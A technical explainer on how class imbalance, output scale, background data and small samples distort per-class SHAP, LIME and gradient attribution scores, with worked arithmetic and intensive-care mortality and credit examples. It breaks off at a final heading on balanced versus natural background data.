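# How class imbalance and small test sets distort per-class attribution scores

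## What a per-class attribution score measures

A classifier sorts examples into classes, such as patients who will or will not develop a disease. It takes a list of input features, such as age and smoking status, and returns a number for each class. Attribution methods divide that number among the features. Each feature's share is its attribution score, which expresses how much the feature contributed to the output. Analysts usually summarise these scores across examples, class by class. This gives each feature a per-class attribution score, from which analysts infer which features the model uses for each class.

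Many datasets have class imbalance, meaning they hold far more examples of one class than of another. A feature that should matter for the rare class may then score near zero, or one class may dominate the chart. Either pattern may reflect how the model uses its inputs, or it may be an artefact of the scale, the reference data, the averaging or the sampling.

### Probabilities and log-odds

A classifier's output can be expressed as a probability or as log-odds. A probability p lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the classes add up to 1. The log-odds of p are ln(p/(1−p)) and have no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.99 to about 4.6, and a probability of 0.01 to about −4.6. Many models compute log-odds and convert them to probabilities only at the end.

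Converting log-odds to probabilities shrinks differences near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) illustrates this with a medical triage note that contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one of them lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in the middle of the scale, from 0.85 to −0.85, would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

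Predicted probabilities for a rare class are mostly low. If a patient's features raise the predicted risk from 0.01 to 0.05, the risk grows fivefold and the log-odds rise by 1.65, but the feature attributions on the probability scale sum to only 0.04.

### Attribution methods in outline

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The method adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes at each step, and averages the changes over all possible orders. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so in practice SHAP fills in the absent features from a set of reference examples, the background data, and averages the outputs. With every feature absent this average is the base value. The SHAP values of one example then obey a sum rule:

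output = base value + sum of the SHAP values

A model with two features, age and smoking, might have a base value of 0.10 and an average output of 0.30 when only age is known, 0.20 when only smoking is known, and 0.60 when both are. Age adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.30. Smoking likewise adds 0.10 or 0.30, so its SHAP value is 0.20. The two SHAP values and the base value add up to the output of 0.60.

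The rule holds separately for each class's output, and each output has its own base value, as the SHAP documentation's *shap.TreeExplainer* page explains. Shapley values are also linear, so an analyst can explain the difference between two classes' outputs by subtracting one class's scores from the other's, as *Shapley in Context* (2026) describes. When the outputs are probabilities, they add up to 1 for every input, so by linearity each feature's SHAP values add up to 0 across the classes. In a two-class model, the scores for the common class are therefore the scores for the rare class with the sign reversed.

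LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many altered copies of one example, gets the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients [are the attribution scores](#).

LIME in its original form explains the probability of one class at a time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) considers fitting it to the unbounded scores that precede the probabilities. These scores suit a linear model better, but the resulting coefficients are further removed from the classifier's final decision. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weighting does not recover the Shapley values, so its coefficients need not obey the sum rule.

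Gradient-based scores start from the slope of a class's output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. The slope is close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature contributed a lot to that output. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients reduce this problem by adding up slopes along a path from a reference input to the example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods alongside SHAP and LIME.

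Permutation importance scores a feature over a whole dataset rather than for a single example. The analyst shuffles the feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's performance falls, which requires the true labels. A per-class version needs a per-class measure of performance, such as the share of rare-class examples that the model classifies correctly.

These methods often disagree, even apart from class imbalance. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They add that disagreement means little unless the methods explain the same output against the same reference.

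### The choices behind a per-class score

After choosing an attribution method, the analyst still has to choose, among other things, which class's output to explain and on which scale. Software defaults often set the scale without the analyst noticing. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer returns scores in probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest but in log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model.

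Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, work out how the output scale affects SHAP values for a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are at their average, the SHAP values are exactly zero in log-odds but positive for the more common class in probabilities. This happens because learning a feature's value removes uncertainty, which is enough to change the average output on a curved scale. The choice of scale can also change the order of the features, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows with two summary plots of the same model.

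Converting a log-odds base value into a probability does not give the model's average predicted probability. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average is 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two probabilities is only 0.74, or 1.05 in log-odds. Kumar and Chandran argue that this gap widens as one class becomes more common, though on the probability scale it must eventually close again, since both figures approach 1.

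Another choice is which examples to explain and average over. These may be all the examples, those truly in the class, or those the model predicts to be in it. In *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, Rai, He and colleagues (2025) explain predictions for 100 patients with lung cancer and 100 without it as separate groups. An average over the true members of a class includes those the model misses, while an average over the predicted members excludes them and includes false positives.

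A per-class score also depends on how the individual contributions are summarized. The plain mean keeps the sign of each contribution, so positive and negative values cancel. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports this signed mean over 2,000 held-out examples because its later comparisons depend on direction. Rai and colleagues describe the mean of the absolute values, which is the more common measure of overall importance and avoids cancellation. An analyst can also take the absolute value of the mean, which removes the sign only after positive and negative values have cancelled.

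Six invented examples show how much the answers can differ. Each example's score is the SHAP value of one feature for the predicted probability of the rare class. Two examples belong to the rare class and score +0.40 and −0.40. The other four belong to the common class and score +0.20, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.30. The model predicts the rare class for the examples that score +0.40 and +0.20.

| Explained examples | Mean | Absolute value of the mean | Mean of absolute values |
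|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All six | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Truly in the rare class | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Predicted to be in the rare class | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The feature is either irrelevant to the rare class or highly important to it, depending on the cell. Rankings can also reverse. A second feature that scored +0.10 on every example would rank above this one by the mean over the true rare-class members, but far below it by the mean of absolute values.

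Some results follow from the arithmetic, whatever the model does. If the explained examples are also the background data, their average output equals the base value, so by the sum rule the features' signed mean scores add up to zero. In a linear model, each feature's signed mean is zero. In a two-class model that returns probabilities, a feature's scores for the two classes differ only in sign, so its mean absolute score over a given set of examples is the same for both classes. Any difference in this mean between the classes must therefore come from explaining different examples for each class.

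Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist that covers much of this: the output and its scale, whether scores are local or aggregated and signed or absolute, and which reference data the analyst used. For per-class scores, the number of explained examples in each class would be a useful addition.

### Prevalence and class count

Prevalence is the share of examples that belong to a class, and the class count is the number of those examples. A prevalence of 1% means 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000, but only six in a dataset of 600. Prevalence sets the weight of a class in any average over the whole dataset. The class count limits how much a model can learn about the class and how precisely an average over its members can be estimated.

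The two are hard to separate in practice. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) studied undersampling, which discards common-class examples until the classes are equal in number. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and Liu measured the average gap between them. On a dataset with 34 rare-class examples among 2,417, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. A model trained on a balanced random subset of the same size, about 50 examples, had a gap of 0.397, so Liu concluded that the small training set was the main cause.

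That control is inconclusive because the subset was balanced as well as small. A model trained on balanced classes that cannot tell them apart will predict about 0.5 for everyone, which is far too high for a class with a prevalence of 1.4%. A better control would keep the original prevalence, but 50 examples would then contain, on average, fewer than one from the rare class. On a larger dataset, where many examples remained after undersampling, the gap still rose from 0.022 to 0.123. Liu interprets this as a real effect of resampling.

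### Where class proportions enter

Class proportions can affect a per-class score through the training data, the background data and the explained examples.

Class proportions in the training data change the model itself. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites early experiments in which skewed classes pushed predictions towards the common class. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, argue that a rare class often supplies too little information to determine what defines it, which encourages the model to rely on cues that merely happen to accompany the class. If an attribution method gives such a cue a high score, the score correctly reflects the model's behaviour. Fixing this unwanted behaviour requires changing the data or the training.

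Changing the class proportions in the background data changes the baseline for SHAP values but not the model's predictions. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's SHAP value as its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. Suppose a symptom has a weight of 2 in log-odds, and that 80% of rare-class patients and 10% of common-class patients have it. For a patient with the symptom, the SHAP value is 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8 against a background of common-class patients, 1.1 against an equal mix of the classes, and 0.4 against rare-class patients alone.

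Changing the class proportions in the explained examples does not change the model, but it can change the average attribution score. An average over all the examples mostly reflects the common class, so it can shrink as the other class becomes rarer. Averaging over only the rare class removes this weighting, but the sampling error is larger when that class has few examples.

When TreeExplainer has no background data, it uses the number of training examples that went down each branch of the trees, according to the SHAP documentation. Rebalancing the classes in the training data then changes both the model and the reference for its scores, which the analyst may not intend.

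## Simulated data in which scores shrink as one class becomes rare

In real data, nobody knows how much each feature should matter, so it is hard to tell whether a low score is wrong. In simulated data, the analyst decides in advance which features carry information. *Model interpretability*, a public teaching notebook of code and commentary, uses simulated data to examine how class imbalance affects four measures of feature importance. The notebook has not been peer reviewed, but research on the subject is thin. Glamocak (2024) writes in *Feature Importance in Imbalanced Binary Classification* that the effect of class imbalance on feature selection has not received proper attention in the scientific literature.

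### The notebook experiment

The simulated datasets start with 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 examples, split about equally between two classes. Of the 20 features, six carry information about the class, four are combinations of those six, and ten are noise. The notebook then discards examples of one class to make it rare, using ten rare-to-common ratios from 1 down to 0.005.

The ratio determines the prevalence, but the class count also depends on the size of the starting dataset. If all the discarded examples come from the rare class, the approximate numbers are:

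| Rare-to-common ratio | Prevalence | Rare-class examples left from 2,000 | Rare-class examples left from 20,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5 | 50 |

A quarter of the remaining examples form a test set, and the rest train random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the examples. The notebook compares four measures of importance:

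- the forest's built-in importance, which adds up how well each feature's splits separate the classes during training and scales the totals to sum to 1
- the mean absolute SHAP value over all the explained examples
- the mean absolute SHAP value over the rare-class examples only
- the mean absolute SHAP value over all the explained examples, scaled to sum to 1 across the features.

As the ratio falls, the mean absolute SHAP value over all examples drops towards zero at every sample size. Scaling the scores to sum to 1, or averaging over the rare class alone, removes most of this effect. Both adjusted scores behave much like the built-in importance, which depends more on the class count than on the ratio.

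When the rare class has few examples, the forests predict less well and useless features become hard to tell from useful ones. With 20,000 starting examples, the scaled SHAP values still separate useful from useless features reasonably well at low ratios.

This confusion probably reflects real model behaviour. At the smallest setting, the forest has only three or four rare-class training examples, and some noise features will separate so few examples from the common class by chance. If the forest splits on those features, their high scores describe the model correctly. The built-in importance, which is calculated without SHAP, shows the same pattern.

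*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a related result for strongly correlated features. It compares the importance rankings of 30 models on simulated data with two groups of five features. With balanced classes, 7 of the 20 pairs of features within groups had an unstable order across models. This rose to 19 pairs at a class ratio of 1:3 and to all 20 at 1:5. The paper attributes this to a rare class constraining the model less, so that more models can fit the data almost equally well while relying on different features. Studies discussed later examine this scarcity in real data by retraining models on loan defaults and frost forecasts.

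The notebook probably understates the uncertainty in its results. It describes its repeated runs as bootstrapping, which normally means resampling the data, but the code refits the forest to the same training set with different random seeds, ten times for the built-in importance and four times for each SHAP measure. The spread between runs therefore doesn't show how much the results would change if a different five or ten rare-class examples had been kept.

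### The output scale and the explained examples

According to the notebook's commentary, SHAP values for two-class problems are usually in log-odds. But the notebook uses random forests, which the SHAP documentation lists as models explained in probabilities. The helper file that computes the SHAP values could in principle convert them, but their fall towards zero is what one would expect on the probability scale.

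The notebook's main code passes only the training data to the object that computes the SHAP values, so the scores describe examples that the forest has already seen. The Dutch bank ING warns in its guide to interpreting tree models that this biases the mean absolute SHAP value. It recommends comparing it with the value on the test data, since a large difference may indicate overfitting or a shift in the data.

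The bias can be large in a random forest. By default, scikit-learn grows each tree until it classifies its own resample perfectly, and each example appears in about 63% of the resamples. A rare-class training example therefore receives a predicted probability of about 0.63 or more for its class, even if every feature is noise. SHAP divides this high output among the features, so averaging over rare-class training examples can give noise features substantial scores that would shrink on new data.

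A default setting of the simulator further complicates the results at the lowest ratios. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.make_classification* page, the function assigns 1% of the class labels at random. With two equal classes, half of those labels will be right by chance, so about 0.5% of the examples are mislabelled. In the largest dataset, about 50 of the 10,000 examples labelled as common therefore resemble the rare class.

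At a ratio of 0.005, only about 50 correctly labelled rare-class examples remain. Even an ideal model could then predict a probability of only about 0.5 for an example that resembles the rare class. According to the notebook's commentary, the features should keep the same importance as examples are discarded, but at this ratio they predict the label less well, so part of the fall in the scores is not an artefact.

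### A limit on how far outputs can move

Most of the shrinkage follows from arithmetic. Let p be the predicted probability of the rare class for one example, and let π be that class's prevalence. If the model is calibrated, the average of p over all the examples is π. If the background data also have the same class mix as the explained examples, the base value is π too. By the sum rule, the SHAP values of one example then add up to p − π, its net score.

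Because π is the average of p, the amounts by which predictions exceed π balance the amounts by which others fall short of it. The average absolute difference is therefore twice the average excess, counting predictions below π as having an excess of zero. For any probability p, the excess is at most p(1−π), and the average of p(1−π) is π(1−π). It follows that:

average of |p − π| ≤ 2π(1−π)

The limit is 0.5 when the prevalence is 0.5, 0.18 when it is 0.1, and 0.0198 when it is 0.01. At the notebook's lowest ratio, the limit is 0.0099, about a fiftieth of its value for balanced classes. Even a perfect model, which predicts 1 for every rare-class example and 0 for every other example, scores exactly the limit and no higher.

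The limit applies to the net score because the sum rule fixes only the total for each example. If one feature scores +0.30 and another −0.29, the net score is 0.01, but the absolute scores add up to 0.59. The sum of absolute scores is always at least as large as the absolute net score and can be much larger, so individual scores can be large even when the net score is small.

If the features are independent, however, the same limit holds for each feature separately. Each step of the SHAP calculation compares the average output before and after one more feature becomes known. The later output varies around the earlier one, so the argument above applies at every step. No feature's mean absolute score over all the examples can then exceed 2π(1−π), although the scores of 20 features together can. The limit may not hold if features are correlated, like the four redundant ones in the notebook,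 and SHAP ignores the correlations when it fills in absent features.

The argument requires only that the average prediction equal the prevalence, not full calibration. Resampling the training data can violate this condition. If undersampling raises the average prediction to 0.4 in a population where the prevalence is 0.01, and the base value rises with it, the limit is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The scores can then look normal because the predicted probabilities are too high. Background data with a different class mix also change the limit because they shift the base value, as in the case of intensive-care deaths discussed below.

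Liu tested whether resampling changes SHAP scores. The test used SMOTE, which adds artificial rare-class examples between real ones. On a credit dataset with 48 features, the importance rankings with and without SMOTE had a correlation of 0.96, and the top features kept roughly the same magnitudes. Liu presents this as an initial check on one dataset. The result is weak evidence about severe imbalance, because about 30% of the applicants in that dataset are bad risks. By the formula above, moving from a prevalence of 0.3 to 0.5 raises the limit only from 0.42 to 0.5.

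The scale of the scores in Liu's check is also uncertain. Liu describes them as explanations of predicted probabilities, computed from the training counts in the trees. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer's probability option does not support using those counts, so the scores may have been in log-odds.

Log-odds have no comparable limit. If only the prevalence changes, the true log-odds of every example shift by the same amount. The base value absorbs this shift, so the SHAP values need not shrink. The same correction comes up again in the lung cancer prediction case.

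### Averaging over mostly common-class examples

According to the notebook, the average score shrinks because, when one class is rare, the base value lies close to the model's output for the common class. Common-class examples therefore need only small SHAP values, and since they make up most of the data, they pull the average towards zero.

For a perfect model with balanced classes, the net score is +0.5 for each rare-class example and −0.5 for each common-class example. When the rare class makes up 1% of the examples, the scores are +0.99 and −0.01. The rare-class scores almost double, but the average absolute net score falls from 0.5 to 0.0198.

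A feature's mean score can shrink as one class becomes rare, even if its score on every example stays the same. Suppose feature A has a mean absolute score of 0.30 on rare-class examples and 0.01 on common-class examples. When the classes are equally common, the overall mean is 0.155. When the rare class makes up 1% of the data, the overall mean is 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.013. More than three-quarters of that figure comes from common-class examples, for which the feature hardly matters.

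The table adds a feature B, which scores 0.05 on rare-class examples and 0.015 on common-class examples. The last two columns show each pair of scores scaled to sum to 100%.

| Explained examples | Score of A | Score of B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rare class only | 0.300 | 0.050 | 86% | 14% |
| Common class only | 0.010 | 0.015 | 40% | 60% |
| All, at 50% prevalence | 0.155 | 0.033 | 83% | 17% |
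| All, at 1% prevalence | 0.013 | 0.015 | 46% | 54% |

Feature A is six times as important as feature B for rare-class examples, but it ranks below B in the average over all examples when that class makes up 1% of the data. Averaging can therefore change the order of features as well as the size of their scores.

### What normalisation fixes and what it hides

According to the notebook's commentary, the features remain in a good order after the scores shrink, and a simple normalisation can solve the problem. This works when all the scores shrink by about the same factor, because dividing by their total removes that factor and makes the pattern visible again.

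The last row of the table shows that normalisation cannot correct a changed order. An analyst studying the rare class needs to average over rare-class examples, preferably from a test set, and accept the larger sampling error.

Normalisation also hides real differences in magnitude. Suppose two features have mean absolute scores of 0.20 and 0.10 in one model, and 0.002 and 0.001 in another. After normalisation, both models show shares of 67% and 33%. If both models are run on the same data, the second barely responds to either feature, which may be the most important fact about it. Normalising each class's scores separately hides differences between classes in the same way.

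Publishing the unscaled total beside the shares would preserve this information. Another option is to divide the scores by 2π(1−π) instead of by their sum. This corrects for the limit that prevalence imposes but still gives low scores to a model whose output hardly changes with its inputs. The correction relies on the assumptions behind the limit, and it does not change the order of the features.

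### Comparing one class with another

In a two-class model that returns probabilities, a feature's scores for the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign. The same holds in log-odds, because the log-odds of 1 − p are the log-odds of p with the sign reversed. On either scale, a feature's mean absolute score can differ between the classes only if the analyst averaged over different examples for each class.

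Such differences can look large without reflecting anything about the features. When the base value is the average output over the explained examples, the net scores average zero. If 1% of those examples belong to the rare class, that class's average net score must be 99 times as large as the common class's, with the opposite sign. For example, if a weak model's output is on average 0.20 higher for rare-class examples than for the others, the average net scores are +0.198 for the rare class and −0.002 for the common class.

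The factor of 99 depends only on the prevalence. It is the same for a weak model and a perfect one, as long as each model's average output differs between the classes, and it is the same in log-odds. Averaging over rare-class examples is therefore sound for comparing features within the rare class, but it tends to make that class look more strongly driven by its features than the common class.

With three or more classes, a feature's scores on the probability scale still sum to zero across the classes, but they can differ in size. Suppose a model has base values of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and predicts probabilities of 0.900, 0.098 and 0.002 for one example. The net scores are +0.300, −0.292 and −0.008. Almost all of the change is a shift in probability between the two common classes.

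The rare class's output cannot fall more than 0.01 below its base value here. The limit derived above is 0.0198 for the rare class, compared with 0.48 and 0.476 for the other two. If the analyst averages over all the examples, the rare class will have short bars even when the model recognises it perfectly.

Using raw scores instead of probabilities removes this limit but creates another problem. Many neural networks convert one raw score per class into probabilities with a function called softmax. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input. Two models can therefore make identical predictions but give different attribution scores for a class's raw score. The difference between two classes' raw scores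 avoids this problem because the added amount cancels.

### Gradients near 0 and 1

Gradient-based scores shrink for a related reason. Lerma and Lucas work out how gradients pass through softmax. For two classes, with z as the log-odds of the rare class and x as a feature, their formula reduces to:

slope of p with respect to x = p(1−p) × slope of z with respect to x

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but 0.0099 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. If a feature has a slope of 2 in log-odds, its slope in probability is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.02 in the others. The factor resembles the limit on SHAP scores, but it depends on the prediction for a single example, not on the prevalence. Rarity reduces most slopes indirectly, by putting most predictions close to 0, where the factor is small.

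Averaging over rare-class examples is a less reliable remedy for gradient scores than for SHAP values. If the model assigns a rare-class example a probability of 0.99 and the base value is 0.01, the SHAP values add up to 0.98, but the gradient at that example is close to zero.

In a two-class model, the factor p(1 − p), which converts log-odds slopes to probability slopes, is the same for every feature of a given example, so it does not change how the features rank within that example. It can change how they rank in an average over several examples, because it gives the most weight to examples with predictions near 0.5. Suppose feature A has a log-odds slope of 1 in an example with p = 0.5 and 0 in an example with p = 0.01, while feature B has slopes of 0 and 10 in the same two examples. On the log-odds scale, B's average is ten times A's. On the probability scale, the averages are 0.125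 for A and about 0.05 for B.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour gradients of the probabilities, partly because raw scores contain the arbitrary amount described above. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which may do better with raw scores. One example is Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps of the image regions that influence a classifier. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients may give more robust results with probabilities.

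They also suggest using the logarithm of the probability. This replaces the factor p(1−p) in the gradient with 1−p, which stays close to 1 when the predicted probability is low but still approaches 0 as the probability approaches 1. In their preliminary tests on image classifiers, the logarithm rarely made a noticeable difference. This is expected for Grad-CAM, because taking the logarithm multiplies all the gradients for one image by the same number, which leaves the relative pattern of the heat map unchanged. An average over many examples of a rare class could change much more, because that number differs between examples.

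## Intensive-care deaths and the choice of background data

The base value for SHAP depends on the background data, which analysts usually draw at random from the training data. A random sample contains few examples of a rare class. In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on how this affects the scores and concluded that the background and the explained examples should each contain equal numbers from every class.

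### The experiment

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Of its 44,918 patients, 8.8% died in hospital. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these deaths from 21 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The network reached an AUC of 0.827 (95% confidence interval 0.814 to 0.841). AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

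They explained the network with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks. The background data had a fixed size and contained either 8.8% or 50% deaths. They explained predictions for either 8,982 patients kept out of training or a subset of 1,579, half of whom had died. To build the subset, they kept every death, sorted the survivors into three clusters of similar patients, and drew equally from each.

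These numbers do not match the paper's stated split of 70% of patients for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The explained patients reportedly came from the validation set, but there were 8,982 of them, which is 20% of the total. If they were the test patients, the same people were used both to rank the variables and to evaluate the rankings.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores in beeswarm plots, which show one dot per patient for each variable. A dot's position gives the SHAP value, and its colour gives the value of the variable. With the natural background, in which 8.8% of patients died, they marked 14 dots that broke the general trend. For example, older age usually raised the predicted risk, but one dot for age showed the opposite. With the balanced background, 11 of the 14 followed the trend. Two more disappeared when the explained examples were also balanced.

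The last irregular dot represented a patient with the fourth-highest chloride level, whose SHAP value for chloride was far higher than that of other patients with similar levels. Liu and colleagues replaced this patient's chloride level with the most similar patient's and left everything else unchanged. The SHAP value turned negative, in line with the trend, and they concluded that the patient was probably a true outlier.

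### Why irregular dots disappear

Balancing the explained examples removed about nine-tenths of the survivors, probably including the two patients whose dots vanished in the second step. Their disappearance is not evidence about the accuracy of the scores. SHAP explains each patient separately, so removing some patients cannot change the scores of the others while the model and the background stay the same. The plot's colour scale may also have changed, since it depends on which patients the plot shows.

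The other 11 dots moved, but a smoother plot is not necessarily more accurate. In a model that adds up a separate term for each variable, a new background shifts all of a variable's dots by the same amount, so an irregular dot stays irregular. The changes must therefore come from the way the network combines variables, the approximation in Deep SHAP, or chance in the choice of background patients.

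A dot off the trend can be correct if the network combines variables. Age may lower the predicted risk for a patient with an unusual set of laboratory results, and the plot should then show it. But some of the irregularity seems to come from the approximation. When Liu and colleagues explained the same network with Gradient SHAP, a different approximation, they marked only five irregular dots, three of which followed the trend with the balanced background. They picked out the dots by eye for both approximations, so the counts are only a rough guide.

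The substitution test on the chloride value would have been useful for the other dots too, because it checks whether an unusual value changes the network's output, which the shape of a plot cannot show.

### Rebuilding the model on the top variables

Liu and colleagues also ranked the variables by mean absolute SHAP value and trained new networks on only the highest-ranked ones, reasoning that a better ranking should put the most predictive variables first. The table gives the AUC of these networks for different shares of deaths in the background data. In every column, the explained examples had the same share of deaths as the background.

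| Variables kept | 8.8% deaths | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 3 | 0.733 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.747 |
| Top 4 | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Top 5 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.775 |
| Top 8 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Top 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 |

A fully balanced background gives the best results for short lists, but from 12 variables on, the columns differ by at most 0.001. With four or five variables, backgrounds with 20%, 30% or 40% deaths also do worse than the natural one. If imbalance were corrupting the ranking, a partial correction should help at least a little.

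The identical values of 0.736 suggest that three of the backgrounds selected the same three variables. If so, the 0.014 gain at 50% may come from a single variable entering the top three. The gain is about as large as the margin of error on the full network's AUC. That margin somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the gain, because the rebuilt networks were tested on the same patients and part of the error cancels. However, the AUC was 0.833 with the top 19 variables and 0.827 with all 21, so small differences arise even where more information should help.

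A larger problem is that the test measures how well the variables predict death, while a SHAP ranking is supposed to describe what the original network relies on. Suppose that network relies mainly on systolic blood pressure, mean blood pressure and age. The two pressures carry much the same information, so a new network might do better with lactate in place of one of them, even though the original list correctly describes the original network.

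Everything here rests on one network, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### How many background examples are enough

Two backgrounds with the same class mix can also give different scores. Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured this variation in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), using the same hospital's data and a similar network. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 and used each one to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients.

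The variance of the absolute age score, summed over all patients, was 153 with 100 background examples and 11 with 1,000. The score for a single patient therefore typically fluctuated by about 0.11 with 100 examples and 0.03 with 1,000, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. If the score were a simple average over independent background examples, its variance would fall tenfold. The measured variance fell about fourteenfold for age and fivefold for heart rate.

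Rankings also became more stable. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and checked how often neighbouring variables kept their order. Agreement rose from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means identical order. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

Some of this fluctuation comes from the class mix. A random background of 100 patients contains about nine deaths on average, but six or twelve would not be unusual. An analyst can remove this variation by fixing the number of deaths in every draw, without balancing the classes. nliulab's *BalanceSHAP*, the library that accompanies the balancing study, lets the user set both the background size and the rare class's share of it. Its demonstration uses 1,000 background examples.

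More recent work confirms that small backgrounds are risky. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used 100 background examples, a common choice in SHAP tutorials, and repeated each explanation five times. For one neural network on a dataset of 45,000 loan records, the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons between two runs. The background may not account for all of these differences, because the randomly chosen feature combinations also varied between runs.

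Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background data with a few cluster centres. The explanations then barely changed from run to run, but on the loan data they were three to eight times as far from the full-background result as those from random samples. Scores can therefore be repeatable without measuring what the analyst intended.

Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance and Stability*, varied dataset size and class balance together, using records of 7,601 Finnish patients with type 2 diabetes. They report more stable SHAP values with larger and balanced data. However, they used the same data for training and as the background, so the model changed whenever the background did. They also list a contrary example, in which a linear model on balanced data had a higher variance with all the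 data (0.0028) than with a tenth of it (0.0001).

An analyst can estimate this uncertainty from a single run. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that a SHAP value is the average of the scores obtained by comparing the example with each background example in turn. The usual margin of error for an average then applies:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × standard deviation of the single-comparison scores / √(number of background examples)

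In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the score for the hour of day was anywhere between −36 and 15 rentals with 100 background examples. Using the full test set narrowed the range to between 0 and 5.1 rentals.

### How the class mix can reverse a score

A larger sample reduces chance variation, but it does not remove the effect of the class mix. Suppose a calibrated model predicts an average risk of 0.30 for patients who die and 0.0675 for those who survive. The base value depends on the share of deaths in the background:

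- with 8.8% deaths: 0.088 × 0.30 + 0.912 × 0.0675 = 0.088
- with 50% deaths: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.0675 = 0.184

For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.15, the SHAP values add up to +0.062 with the natural background and −0.034 with the balanced one. The prediction is the same, but the variables together raise the predicted risk in one explanation and lower it in the other.

The same can happen to a single variable. The table splits the total between lactate and the other variables. The scores in the first two rows are invented, and the last two rows follow from them by Merrick and Taly's result.

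| Background | Base value | Lactate | Other variables | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Survivors only | 0.0675 | +0.0500 | +0.0325 | +0.0825 |
| Deaths only | 0.300 | −0.120 | −0.030 | −0.150 |
| 8.8% deaths | 0.088 | +0.035 | +0.027 | +0.062 |
| 50% deaths | 0.184 | −0.035 | +0.001 | −0.034 |

This patient's lactate is high for a survivor and low for someone who died. The absolute value of the lactate score is 0.035 with either background mix, so a bar chart of absolute values would hide the change in sign.

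Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, found a similar reversal in real credit data. They explained the prediction for one borrower who had defaulted, using three backgrounds: all applicants, defaulters only, and customers who had repaid. The attribution for the share of available credit in use changed sign when they compared the borrower with defaulters only. The explanation based on all applicants resembled the one based on customers who had repaid, because most applicants had repaid.

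The intensive-care network was probably not calibrated, so its base values may have been quite different from those in the constructed example. Liu and colleagues trained it with a weighted loss, which gave errors on deaths a weight of 0.92 and errors on survivors a weight of 0.08. For a patient whose true risk is p, the output that minimises this loss is:

0.92p / (0.92p + 0.08(1−p))

At a true risk of 0.088, the ideal output is 0.53. A network that fully minimised the loss would have an average output between 0.088 and 0.53, depending on how well it separated the classes. A background with 8.8% deaths therefore does not guarantee a base value near 0.088. The AUC cannot be used to check this, because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

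### Balanced or natural background

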